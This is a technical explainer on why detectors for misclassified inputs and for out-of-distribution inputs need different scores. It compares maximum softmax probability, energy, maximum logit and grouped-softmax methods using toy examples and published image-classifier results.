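# Why misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs need different detectors

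## Two kinds of failure and the 2016 baseline that used one score for both

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it then returns a class for every input, even when none of the classes fits well. Where wrong labels would cause problems, developers can add a reject option, which computes a score for each prediction. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the prediction and passes the input to a person. The choice of score matters because a classifier can fail in two different ways, and a score that detects one kind of failure may miss the other.

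Suppose engineers train a network on photographs of cats and dogs, and its only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog". It labels a badly out-of-focus photograph of a cat "dog", and it labels a photograph of an aeroplane "dog" as well. The network could have labelled the cat correctly, but neither of its outputs is correct for an aeroplane.

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source and classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source. An OOD input usually belongs to none of the trained classes, as with the aeroplane. For this network, a wolf would be near OOD because it resembles the training images, and the aeroplane is far OOD. A new camera that changes how the cats and dogs look, but not their classes, causes a covariate shift.

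Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, sort a deployed classifier's inputs into three groups: ID inputs that it labels correctly (ID correct), ID inputs that it labels wrongly (ID wrong), and OOD inputs. Misclassification detection means ranking ID wrong inputs below ID correct ones. OOD detection means ranking all ID inputs above OOD ones. ID wrong inputs should therefore rank low in the first task but high in the second. A perfect misclassification detector ranks the blurry cat below every correctly labelled input, whereas a perfect OOD detector ranks it, like every other cat and dog, above the aeroplane.

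The distinction is older than deep learning. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces work on rejection back to 1970 and divides it into two types. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for instance because two classes overlap. More training data may not help there. Novelty rejection, which Dubuisson and Masson called distance rejection in 1993, covers inputs very unlike the training examples. The two types need different information. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a component that only compares inputs with the training data, and ignores the classifier's output, can reject novelties but has no information about the classifier's mistakes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses the same two terms.

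### Logits, probabilities and distances

Most scores start from the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and the last layer turns the feature vector into one number per class, the logit. Write $v_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

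$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

If the blurry cat has a logit of 6 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is $e^7/(e^6+e^7)$, or 0.73.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k$. Entropy uses all of them:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally, so detectors use its negative as a confidence score. With two classes, negative entropy and MSP always rank inputs in the same order. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but the second set has higher entropy.

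Two other scores skip the conversion to probabilities. The maximum logit is $\max_k v_k$, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, put forward as a baseline for classifiers with many classes. The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{v_k}$$

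Liu and colleagues call this quantity the negative energy because energy in physics has the opposite sign. A higher score means a more familiar input. The score lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, and it is close to the maximum logit when one logit dominates.

Taking the logarithm of MSP connects all three:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k v_k - S_{\text{energy}}$$

MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards any information in their overall level. Adding 10 to every logit leaves each probability unchanged but raises both the maximum logit and the energy score by 10. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and automobile. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, had nearly equal MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their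 energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have higher logits because training pushes the logit of the true class up and the others down. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't change if all of an input's logits rise or fall by the same amount. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers better, empirical support. It finds that familiar and OOD inputs have similar average logits, but OOD inputs tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the other classes. This flatter profile lowers MSP as well as the maximum logit, which is one reason why MSP works for OOD detection to the extent that it does.

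Feature-based scores go one step further back, to the feature vector itself. The standard example is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned into a detector. They run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary around their class mean. For a new input with features $f$, the score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units that allow for that variation:

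$$M = \max_c \, -(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

Unlike a softmax score, the squared distance $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ includes a term, $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, that is the same for every class. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same $\Sigma$, these distances determine the class probabilities. Normalising the probabilities cancels the shared term, and the remaining terms are linear in $f$, just like logits. The cancelled term grows fastest as $f$ moves far from the class means, so an aeroplane can lie a long way from both the cats and the dogs and still get a high MSP because it falls deep on the dog side of the boundary.

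In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD set. The distance alone gave an AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Adding distances from earlier layers and a small adjustment to each input raised it to 99.1%.

### Measuring the scores on ten inputs

The table below gives made-up logits for ten inputs to the cat-and-dog network, sorted by MSP. Six inputs are ID correct, two are ID wrong and two are OOD.

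| Input | Group | Logits (cat, dog) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | ID correct | 9.0, 1.0 | 1.000 | 9.00 |
| Clear dog | ID correct | 2.0, 8.0 | 0.998 | 8.00 |
| Cat on a sofa | ID correct | 8.5, 3.5 | 0.993 | 8.51 |
| Dog in long grass | ID correct | 3.5, 7.5 | 0.982 | 7.52 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 1.0, 4.5 | 0.971 | 4.53 |
| Cat from behind | ID correct | 6.0, 3.0 | 0.953 | 6.05 |
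| Small dog, labelled "cat" | ID wrong | 7.0, 4.5 | 0.924 | 7.08 |
| Dog in shade | ID correct | 4.5, 6.5 | 0.881 | 6.63 |
| Page of text | OOD | 2.0, 3.5 | 0.818 | 3.70 |
| Blurry cat, labelled "dog" | ID wrong | 6.0, 7.0 | 0.731 | 7.31 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input to be accepted scores above a randomly chosen input to be rejected. It depends only on the order of the scores, and chance is 50%. For misclassification detection, there are 6 × 2 = 12 pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified input. MSP orders all of them properly except one, where the dog in shade scores below the small dog, so its AUROC is 11/12, or 92%. For OOD detection, there are 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, because the two misclassified inputs now count among those to be accepted. MSP orders 11 of these properly, for an AUROC of 69%. The energy score orders all 16 OOD pairs properly but only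 8 of the 12 misclassification pairs, for AUROCs of 100% and 67%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only eight ID inputs, the threshold must accept all eight to reach 95%. The lowest MSP score among them belongs to the blurry cat, which the network misclassified, so the MSP threshold must drop to 0.731 to accept it. That threshold also accepts both OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 100%. With the energy score, a threshold of 6.05 accepts every ID input and neither OOD input, so FPR95 is 0%.

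For misclassification, many researchers prefer to measure how well a system performs after it rejects some inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot selective risk against coverage for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. When inputs are ranked by MSP, the error rate is about 29% if the network accepts everything and about 6% if it accepts only the more confident half.

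The area under this curve is AURC, and lower is better. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe it as the foremost measure for selective classifiers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the simplest way to compute it is to average the selective risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage. If the eight ID inputs in the toy set are accepted one by one in order of MSP, the first five are correct. The sixth, the small dog, is misclassified, so the risk rises to 1/6. It then falls to 1/7 and rises to 2/8 with the blurry cat. The average over the eight steps is 0.070. In order of energy score, the two errors come fifth and sixth, and AURC is 0.134.

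Even a perfect ranking, with both errors last, would give an AURC of 0.049, so AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. Geifman and colleagues subtract the best possible AURC when they compare scores across problems, and call the remainder excess AURC.

The pattern is weaker in practice than in the toy numbers, but it does occur. Xia and Bouganis found that, on a 200-class ImageNet classifier, energy was better than MSP at OOD detection but worse at separating errors from correct predictions. Later benchmarks test how general this is by ranking the same scores on both tasks.

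### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated the two tasks as closely related and used maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both. They intended it as a simple baseline for later methods to beat, and later work used it that way.

For their image experiments, they trained a small fully connected network with three layers of 256 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a wide residual network, a much deeper design for photographs. To test misclassification detection, they split each test set into correct and wrong predictions and measured how well MSP separated them. To test OOD detection, they gave the CIFAR networks photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and images of random Gaussian noise. They gave the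 MNIST network characters from other alphabets, typeface letters, black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and two kinds of noise. The OOD columns below pool these sources for each network.

| Dataset | Test error | AUROC, errors | AUROC, OOD | Mean MSP, ID wrong | Mean MSP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 96% | 80% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 90% | 66% | 63% |

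These were encouraging numbers for such a simple score. MSP was badly misleading as a probability, since the MNIST network gave Gaussian noise an average of 91%. But correct predictions had higher values still, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Even when AUROC is high, many flagged inputs can still be correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged inputs are errors. On MNIST, where errors are rare, it was 48%, compared with 1.7% for a random detector and an AUROC of 97%.

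The last two columns show why one score seemed enough. For the CIFAR-10 network, the mean MSP was 80% on wrong predictions and 74% on OOD images. For the CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 66% and 63%. Errors and OOD images both appeared to be low-confidence inputs, so a threshold that removed one would remove much of the other. However, the pooled averages hide some variation among OOD images. For the CIFAR-100 network, the mean was 56% on SUN scenes, ten points below the mean for errors, and 77% on noise, eleven points above it.

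Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a different statistic, the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution. This equals $\log K - H$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $H$ is the entropy, so for a fixed $K$ it ranks inputs exactly as negative entropy does. They report in a footnote that its results were highly correlated with those of MSP, so readers in 2016 had little reason to use separate indicators for errors and unfamiliar inputs. The agreement is less informative than it seemed, because both statistics come from the same softmax probabilities and neither measures the overall level of the logits or the distance of the features from the training data.

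Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID side of the OOD test in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all test images. The base rates they report fit the narrower description. Both CIFAR test sets contain 10,000 images, yet in the noise test the ID share is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, about what one would expect if the misclassified images were excluded. If so, the OOD figures compare only correctly classified ID images with OOD images, and leave out the misclassified ID images, on which the two tasks differ.

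On CIFAR-100, about a fifth of the ID images are misclassified. Suppose MSP separates these errors from OOD images no better than chance, which is plausible when their mean scores are 66% and 63%. Counting the errors as ID would then lower the AUROC from 90% to roughly 0.79 × 90 + 0.21 × 50, or 82%. On CIFAR-10, where about one ID image in twenty is misclassified, the same calculation gives a drop of only about two points.

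A re-test a year later gave results consistent with this. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) applied MSP to two newer networks and seven OOD sets, using the CIFAR test images as in-distribution data. AUROC ranged from 91% to 99.5% on CIFAR-10 but only from 70% to 84% on CIFAR-100. Their networks and most of their OOD images differed from those of 2016, so the missing errors may not account for the whole drop. The number of classes also has its own effect, which experiments on ImageNet classifiers have examined.

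MSP looked worse when measured by FPR95. One of the CIFAR-100 networks that Liang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 84% against Gaussian noise but an FPR95 of 99%, so at the standard threshold it would have accepted nearly all the noise. That network mislabelled 20% of its ID test images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept at least three quarters of those errors. Because MSP is designed to give errors the lowest scores, that threshold has to be very low. Measuring OOD detection this way therefore penalises MSP for giving wrong answers low scores, which a user might well want.

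The language experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel already suggested that the same score could work better on one task than on the other. For a classifier of film reviews as positive or negative, MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 82% and reviews of other products with 95%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the AUROC was 89% on errors but 75% on posts from five subjects held out of training. The gap was largest for a program that labels words by part of speech. It was trained on newspaper text, and the AUROC was 96% on errors, 80% on tweets and 61% on blog posts. Its mean MSP was 71% on wrong predictions and 93% on the blog words, so it was more confident on the unfamiliar words than on its own errors.

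Some of these cases are covariate shift. A verb in a blog post is still a verb, and the program may well have labelled it correctly, in which case high confidence was appropriate. The held-out newsgroups are strictly OOD, so the fourteen-point gap there is harder to explain this way.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that did not rely on softmax alone. They attached a second network to the classifier to reconstruct the input, then trained a small module to tell clean inputs from distorted ones using the internal features and the reconstruction. They tested it on OOD inputs only. On speech recordings with added background noise or in another language, average AUROC rose from 80% with MSP to 97%. The recordings were unfamiliar, but the distortions raised the classifier's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax statistics were of little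 use for this reason. They offered the module as a direction for future work and kept MSP as the common baseline.

### Misclassified images as stand-ins for OOD images

The best early evidence that errors and OOD inputs behave alike came from work on choosing a detector's threshold. Researchers can test thresholds on a sample of OOD inputs, but nobody knows before deployment which OOD inputs will arrive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) proposed using the classifier's mistakes on held-out ID images instead.

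Their paper is mainly about a new score. They add a branch to the network that outputs a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 alongside the class probabilities $p$. During training the network can obtain "hints": the loss applies to a mixture of its prediction and the correct answer $y$,

$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y,$$

so a low $c$ brings $p'$ close to the right answer. A penalty proportional to $-\log c$ makes low confidence expensive. The total loss is smallest when $c$ is low on the images that the network would otherwise get wrong, and high elsewhere. For this to work the network needs a steady supply of mistakes during training, and DeVries and Taylor used heavy image distortion to keep them coming. The branch thus learns from errors alone, with no OOD images, and yet it beat MSP at OOD detection in nearly all their tests. That result also suggests that the two groups have something in common.

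The threshold experiment used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and three network designs, with results averaged over five training runs. The OOD set pooled five collections: a cropped and a resized version each of TinyImageNet (objects) and LSUN (scenes), and a resized version of iSUN (scenes). The experiment measured detection error, which is the average of the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. DeVries and Taylor first chose a threshold using real OOD images. They then chose another to separate correctly classified from misclassified CIFAR-10 images, and applied it unchanged to the OOD task.

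| Network | MSP, threshold from OOD | MSP, threshold from errors | Learned confidence, threshold from OOD | Learned confidence, threshold from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The substitution worsened results with MSP by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. With the learned confidence, it worsened them by 0.9 to 1.8 points, enough on DenseNet to turn a small lead over MSP into a deficit. It is still a usable method when no OOD sample is available.

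In every test, the threshold set using misclassified images was higher than the best threshold for OOD images. DeVries and Taylor call it conservative because it lets fewer OOD images through and rejects more ID images. Detection error weighs these two kinds of mistake equally and does not show how the balance between them changed. A higher threshold would also be expected if misclassified images tended to score somewhat above OOD images, as they did for CIFAR-10 in the 2016 averages. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because misclassified images should be rejected in one task and accepted in the other.

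The pooling is a strength of the design, because a deployed system has to use a single threshold. DeVries and Taylor used one threshold for all five collections for this reason. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticises benchmarks that in effect allow a separate threshold for each OOD dataset.

The range of images was narrow, though. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes and the networks mislabelled only about 3 to 5% of the test images, so the experiment did not test a classifier with many similar classes or frequent errors. None of the five collections was chosen to be close to CIFAR-10, and some were easier to detect than they appeared. *CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, found that the commonly used resized LSUN and ImageNet images contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing step, and that simple image statistics could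 detect them. A threshold that works on such images may do much worse on a photo of a wolf, which resembles the dogs in CIFAR-10.

The experiment tested, for one score at a time, whether a cut-off that suits errors also suits OOD images. It did not compare different scores across the two tasks. One cut-off can suit both groups even if a different score would rank one of them far better, and the choice of detector depends on whether such a score exists.

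The learned confidence itself failed on a larger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on a network trained to recognise the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. Its average AUROC over five OOD sets was 31%, well below chance, compared with 76% for MSP and 86% for the maximum logit.

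## ImageNet classifiers with 50 to 1,000 classes: how class count spreads predictions

Most of the image classifiers described so far had ten or 100 classes. ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs for training larger classifiers, has 1,000, and many of them look alike, including more than 100 kinds of dog. MSP is much worse at OOD detection on classifiers of this size. Some researchers blame the number of classes, and others blame the similarity between them. The two are hard to separate because adding classes usually adds similar ones, but the choice of score depends on which is responsible.

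### Huang and Li's class-count experiment

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes from ImageNet-1K, with 700 training images per class. They trained a classifier of the same design on each subset and used MSP to separate ID images from four OOD sets: plants from iNaturalist, natural scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures. Average FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at the standard threshold, rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

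The training set grew with the number of classes, from 35,000 images to 700,000. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Li kept the total at 35,000, which left only 35 images per class when there were 1,000 classes. FPR95 then rose by 57 points on the iNaturalist plants, compared with 42 points in the original version, and from 14% to 88% on Places. Having fewer images per class makes the problem worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because the original version always had 700 images per class.

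Huang and Li suggest that more classes create more ways for OOD inputs to occur. This doesn't explain the rise very well, because the OOD test sets stayed the same while the number of classes changed. A classifier with more classes does, however, have more chances to match an unfamiliar image to one of them. It also mislabels more ID images, about a quarter of them with all 1,000 classes, and giving those errors low scores raises MSP's FPR95. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell as well.

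The classes also became more alike as their number grew, so the experiment varied class count and similarity together. If a random subset of 50 classes includes a particular breed of dog, the chance that it also includes the most similar breed is 49/999, or about 5%. The full set of 1,000 classes always includes both.

### Why a familiar image can have a low MSP

Write $v_{(1)}$ for the largest logit, $v_{(2)}$ for the next largest, and so on. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{v_{(1)}}$ gives

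$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{-(v_{(1)} - v_{(j)})}}$$

Every other class adds to the sum, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with its distance below the top logit. A class 0.2 below the top adds 0.82. A class 5 below adds only 0.0067, so it takes about 120 of them to add as much. MSP can therefore be low because of one close class or many distant ones.

Because the formula contains only differences between logits, MSP ignores their overall level, which the maximum logit and the energy score keep.

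Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the maximum logit as a baseline, attribute the MSP's trouble on ImageNet to similar classes. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 have little in common, but many ImageNet classes resemble others. A classifier that sees a dog may divide its probability between several breeds, and the low MSP then makes the dog look unfamiliar even though only the breed is in doubt. Photographs with several valid labels can also lower the MSP in this way.

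In a made-up example, an image of an ambiguous dog has one close competitor to its top class, with logits of 12 and 11.8 for two breeds and 0 for every other class. An image of an unfamiliar object has many weak competitors, with a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the rest.

| Input | Number of classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dog | 10 | 0.55 | 12 | 12.6 |
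| Unfamiliar object | 10 | 0.94 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Ambiguous dog | 1,000 | 0.55 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1,000 | 0.13 | 5 | 7.0 |

The maximum logit and the energy score rank the dog as more familiar than the object with both ten and 1,000 classes. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) wrongly ranks the object as more familiar with ten classes, but ranks them correctly with 1,000 because the 999 distant classes lower the object's MSP to 0.13 and hardly change the dog's.

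In this example, MSP improves at OOD detection as the number of classes grows, which is the opposite of what Huang and Li found. A larger denominator alone can't explain their result, because it lowers MSP most for inputs with a weak top logit, which tend to be unfamiliar. Overlap between classes has the opposite effect because it lowers MSP for familiar inputs. A clear photograph of a dog with a logit of 12 for its breed and 0 for every other class has an MSP of almost 1. If the classifier gains five similar breeds, each with a logit of 11 for this photograph, MSP falls to 0.35, while the maximum logit stays at 12.

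The ambiguous dog's low MSP is a fault only for OOD detection. If the probabilities are accurate, the top label is wrong 45% of the time, and a system designed to avoid errors should withhold it. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) formalizes this argument. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 55% of its predicted labels are correct among inputs with an MSP of 0.55. MSP is then the optimal score for selective classification, meaning that no other score accepts more correct predictions at the same rate of accepted errors. A classifier can't be calibrated on OOD inputs, because every label is wrong for them and MSP is always above zero.

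The difference between the top two logits is also optimal if, in addition, the remaining classes have negligible probability. This holds for the dog but not for the unfamiliar object in the 1,000-class classifier, where the 999 classes other than the top one share 87% of the probability.

### Maximum logit on ten, 365 and 1,000 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on classifiers of different sizes. The figures are average AUROCs for OOD detection.

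| Training set | Classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08% | 90.22% | 0.14 |
| Places365 | 365 | 76.0% | 85.8% | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 85.2% | 87.2% | 2.0 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is negligible, so researchers who worked only with small datasets had little reason to look for an alternative to MSP. But the gain doesn't simply grow with the number of classes. It was about five times as large on Places365 as on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has nearly three times as many classes. Overlap between classes may be part of the reason, since Places365 has separate classes for scenes as similar as a forest path and a forest road. The OOD sets also differed somewhat, so the comparison is loose.

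The maximum logit's gains over MSP varied widely across OOD sets. On Places365, most of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%, and from textures, where it rose from 65% to 79%. The hardest OOD set was Places69, which contains scenes from categories missing from Places365. AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% on that set, and FPR95 was 88% with MSP and 89% with the maximum logit. On ImageNet, the largest improvement for natural images was on textures, where AUROC rose from 80% to 87%. The individual ImageNet results for MSP average about 84%, slightly below the printed mean, so the true gain on ImageNet may be more than two points.

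The 2022 version of the paper adds a much larger test. Hendrycks and colleagues took networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, and used photographs of species outside those classes as OOD inputs. With a residual network, average AUROC was 54.6% for MSP and 63.2% for the maximum logit. Two other network designs gave similar results. On amphibians, MSP scored 40%, so the amphibians tended to have higher confidence than the familiar images. Spreading could produce this if the familiar images had many closely competing classes and the amphibians resembled one class in particular. The maximum logit, which omits the division by the other classes, raised the figure to 48%, still below chance.

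Another experiment suggests that the softmax probabilities contain information about familiarity that MSP discards. For each class, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the held-out images that the network assigned to it, which gave a typical pattern for that class. They then scored each new image by how much its probabilities differed from the closest pattern, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this method, called KL matching, a dog whose probability is split between two breeds can still count as familiar if dogs of that breed usually produce the same split. KL matching performed as well as the maximum logit on Places365 and slightly better on ImageNet.

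Having several plausible classes can also mislead a detector when the network has far fewer classes than an ImageNet classifier. When a network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, both classes are plausible along the border between two objects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MSP often marks these borders as anomalies. The maximum logit does so less, possibly because one class's logit rises as the other's falls. On a set of real driving photographs, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 14.0%, compared with 24.5% for MSP.

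All of these experiments measure OOD detection. For errors, the comparison comes out the other way in Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They split the top two logits into an average and a difference:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{(1)} + v_{(2)}), \qquad \delta = v_{(1)} - v_{(2)}, \qquad \max_k v_k = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$$

They call $\mu$ typicality, because it measures how strongly the image matches the leading classes, and $\delta$ separability. In the example above, the ambiguous dog has a typicality of 11.9 and a separability of 0.2, while the unfamiliar object has a typicality of 2.5 and a separability of 5. The maximum logit combines the two quantities, while the difference between the top two logits, often called the margin, depends only on separability.

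Sahoo and colleagues tested these scores on three pre-trained vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Each score ranked the same set of predictions. On NICO++, which has 60 object categories photographed in six kinds of setting, they set thresholds to accept about 80% of images. The error rate among accepted images was 3.9 to 4.3 points higher with the maximum logit than with the margin. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, it was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher. The margin also gave a lower error measure over the full range of acceptance rates in all nine combinations of model and task. With two classes, MSP ranks images exactly as the margin does, so the Waterbirds result also applies to MSP.

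Their paper mainly examines whether a score rejects some groups of images more than others. By that measure, the maximum logit did better than the margin on Waterbirds, a dataset of images showing birds against land or water backgrounds. The margin rejected too many birds whose background didn't match their usual habitat. A low margin can therefore reflect a conflict between object and background, as well as two similar classes.

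*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about selective prediction for rare diseases. If something about a case shifts all candidates' scores together, the margin stays the same, but the top score moves and may change how cases rank against each other. The paper also warns that cancelling a shared shift doesn't guarantee a good confidence score, so the score's quality has to be measured. The shared shift is mostly noise for detecting errors, but it can help detect OOD inputs, because low scores across all classes may mean that the input matches none of them.

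### Grouping similar classes

Another approach keeps similar classes from competing in the score for how familiar an image is. Huang and Li divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gave each group its own softmax with an added class called "others". The loss is the sum of the eight groups' losses. During training, a photograph of a husky is labeled "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. Each image therefore acts as an outlier for seven groups, so the method needs no OOD images.

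To classify an image, the system picks the class with the highest probability within its own group, leaving out "others". To judge familiarity, it uses the lowest "others" probability in any group $g$:

$$S_{\text{MOS}} = -\min_g \, p^{(g)}_{\text{others}}$$

An image that fits at least one group has a low "others" probability in that group and a score near 0, while an image that fits none has a high "others" probability in every group and a score near −1. If the classifier is unsure which of two breeds a dog is, the "others" probability in the animal group should still be low, because both breeds are animals.

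Huang and Li compared this score, which they call the minimum others score (MOS), with existing methods on the full ImageNet-1K and averaged the results over their four OOD sets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.29% | 76.96% |
| Energy | 82.74% | 71.03% |
| KL matching | 83.82% | 54.30% |
| MOS | 90.11% | 39.97% |

Grouping nearly halved FPR95 relative to MSP, and accuracy barely changed (75.16% compared with 75.20%). On Textures, however, KL matching did better than MOS, with an FPR95 of 50% compared with 60%. Energy, which takes account of the overall level of the logits, improved on MSP by only six points, so using unnormalised logits solves a small part of the problem on these OOD sets.

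MOS was less sensitive than MSP to the number of classes. As the classifier grew from 50 to 1,000 classes, FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 21% to 63% with MSP but by only five points with MOS. But in the version with 35,000 training images in total, FPR95 on Places rose by 39 points even with MOS.

Smaller softmaxes alone are not enough. When Huang and Li repeated the experiment with eight random groups of 125 classes each, average FPR95 was 68%, compared with 40% for groups based on meaning and 59% for groups formed by clustering the network's features. Random grouping probably does worse because it puts two similar breeds in different groups about seven times out of eight. For an ambiguous dog, each of those groups then splits its probability between a breed and "others", which raises the "others" probability that is supposed to indicate novelty. Dividing the categories further also removed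 the benefit. With 789 groups based on meaning, many of which must contain a single class, FPR95 was 81%, slightly worse than MSP.

MOS should be poor at detecting errors for the same reason it is good at OOD detection, although Huang and Li didn't test this. Confusion between two breeds in the same group barely changes the score, so the ambiguous dog would look safe to accept. But the probability of the chosen breed within its group would still be close to one half. A system could use that probability to detect errors and MOS to detect novel inputs, without a second network.

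### One hundred classes, coarse or fine

A more direct way to study similarity is to keep the number of classes fixed. Long, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, using the 126 dog classes they identified in ImageNet. They selected 100 of these at random and trained two kinds of classifier from scratch, three times each. Both kinds had 100 classes. The fine classifier had one class for each of the 100 breeds, while the coarse classifier had a single class for all 100 breeds and 99 classes of other things.

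They then ran two OOD tests. One used 20 non-dog object classes that neither classifier had seen. The other used the 26 remaining breeds as OOD images and the 100 selected breeds as ID images. The figures are AUROCs, and "nearest neighbour" is a feature-based score that measures the distance to the closest training images.

| Score | New objects, coarse | New objects, fine | New breeds, coarse | New breeds, fine |
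|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.1% | 95.2% | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 80.7% | 97.8% | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 74.7% | 98.0% | 50.3% | 75.4% |

The fine classifier did better at OOD detection in every column, so similar classes do not always make it harder. The pattern held when Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random selections of classes.

The classifiers differed in the variety of their training images as well as in fineness. The fine classifier was trained only on dogs, so any other object was far OOD for it. The coarse classifier's ID images covered 99 other kinds of object, and a new object could easily resemble one of them. This probably explains much of the fourteen-point difference for MSP on new objects.

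The test with new breeds is better controlled because both classifiers were tested on the same images. The coarse classifier performed at chance, which is reasonable because it had learned to call every breed "dog", and that label is also correct for a new breed. By the definition used here, these images are OOD only for the fine classifier. The fine classifier reached only 74% to 76%, so new breeds remained hard to detect.

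The table supports a narrower version of the spreading explanation. With coarse classes, energy and MSP were almost equal. With fine classes, energy led by 2.6 points on new objects and 2.2 on new breeds. In nine repeated runs, energy led on new objects by 2.5 points with fine classes and trailed by 0.1 with coarse classes. The number of classes was always 100, so similarity between classes seems to weaken MSP relative to scores that use the level of the logits, even where it makes OOD detection easier overall. The training images also differed, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

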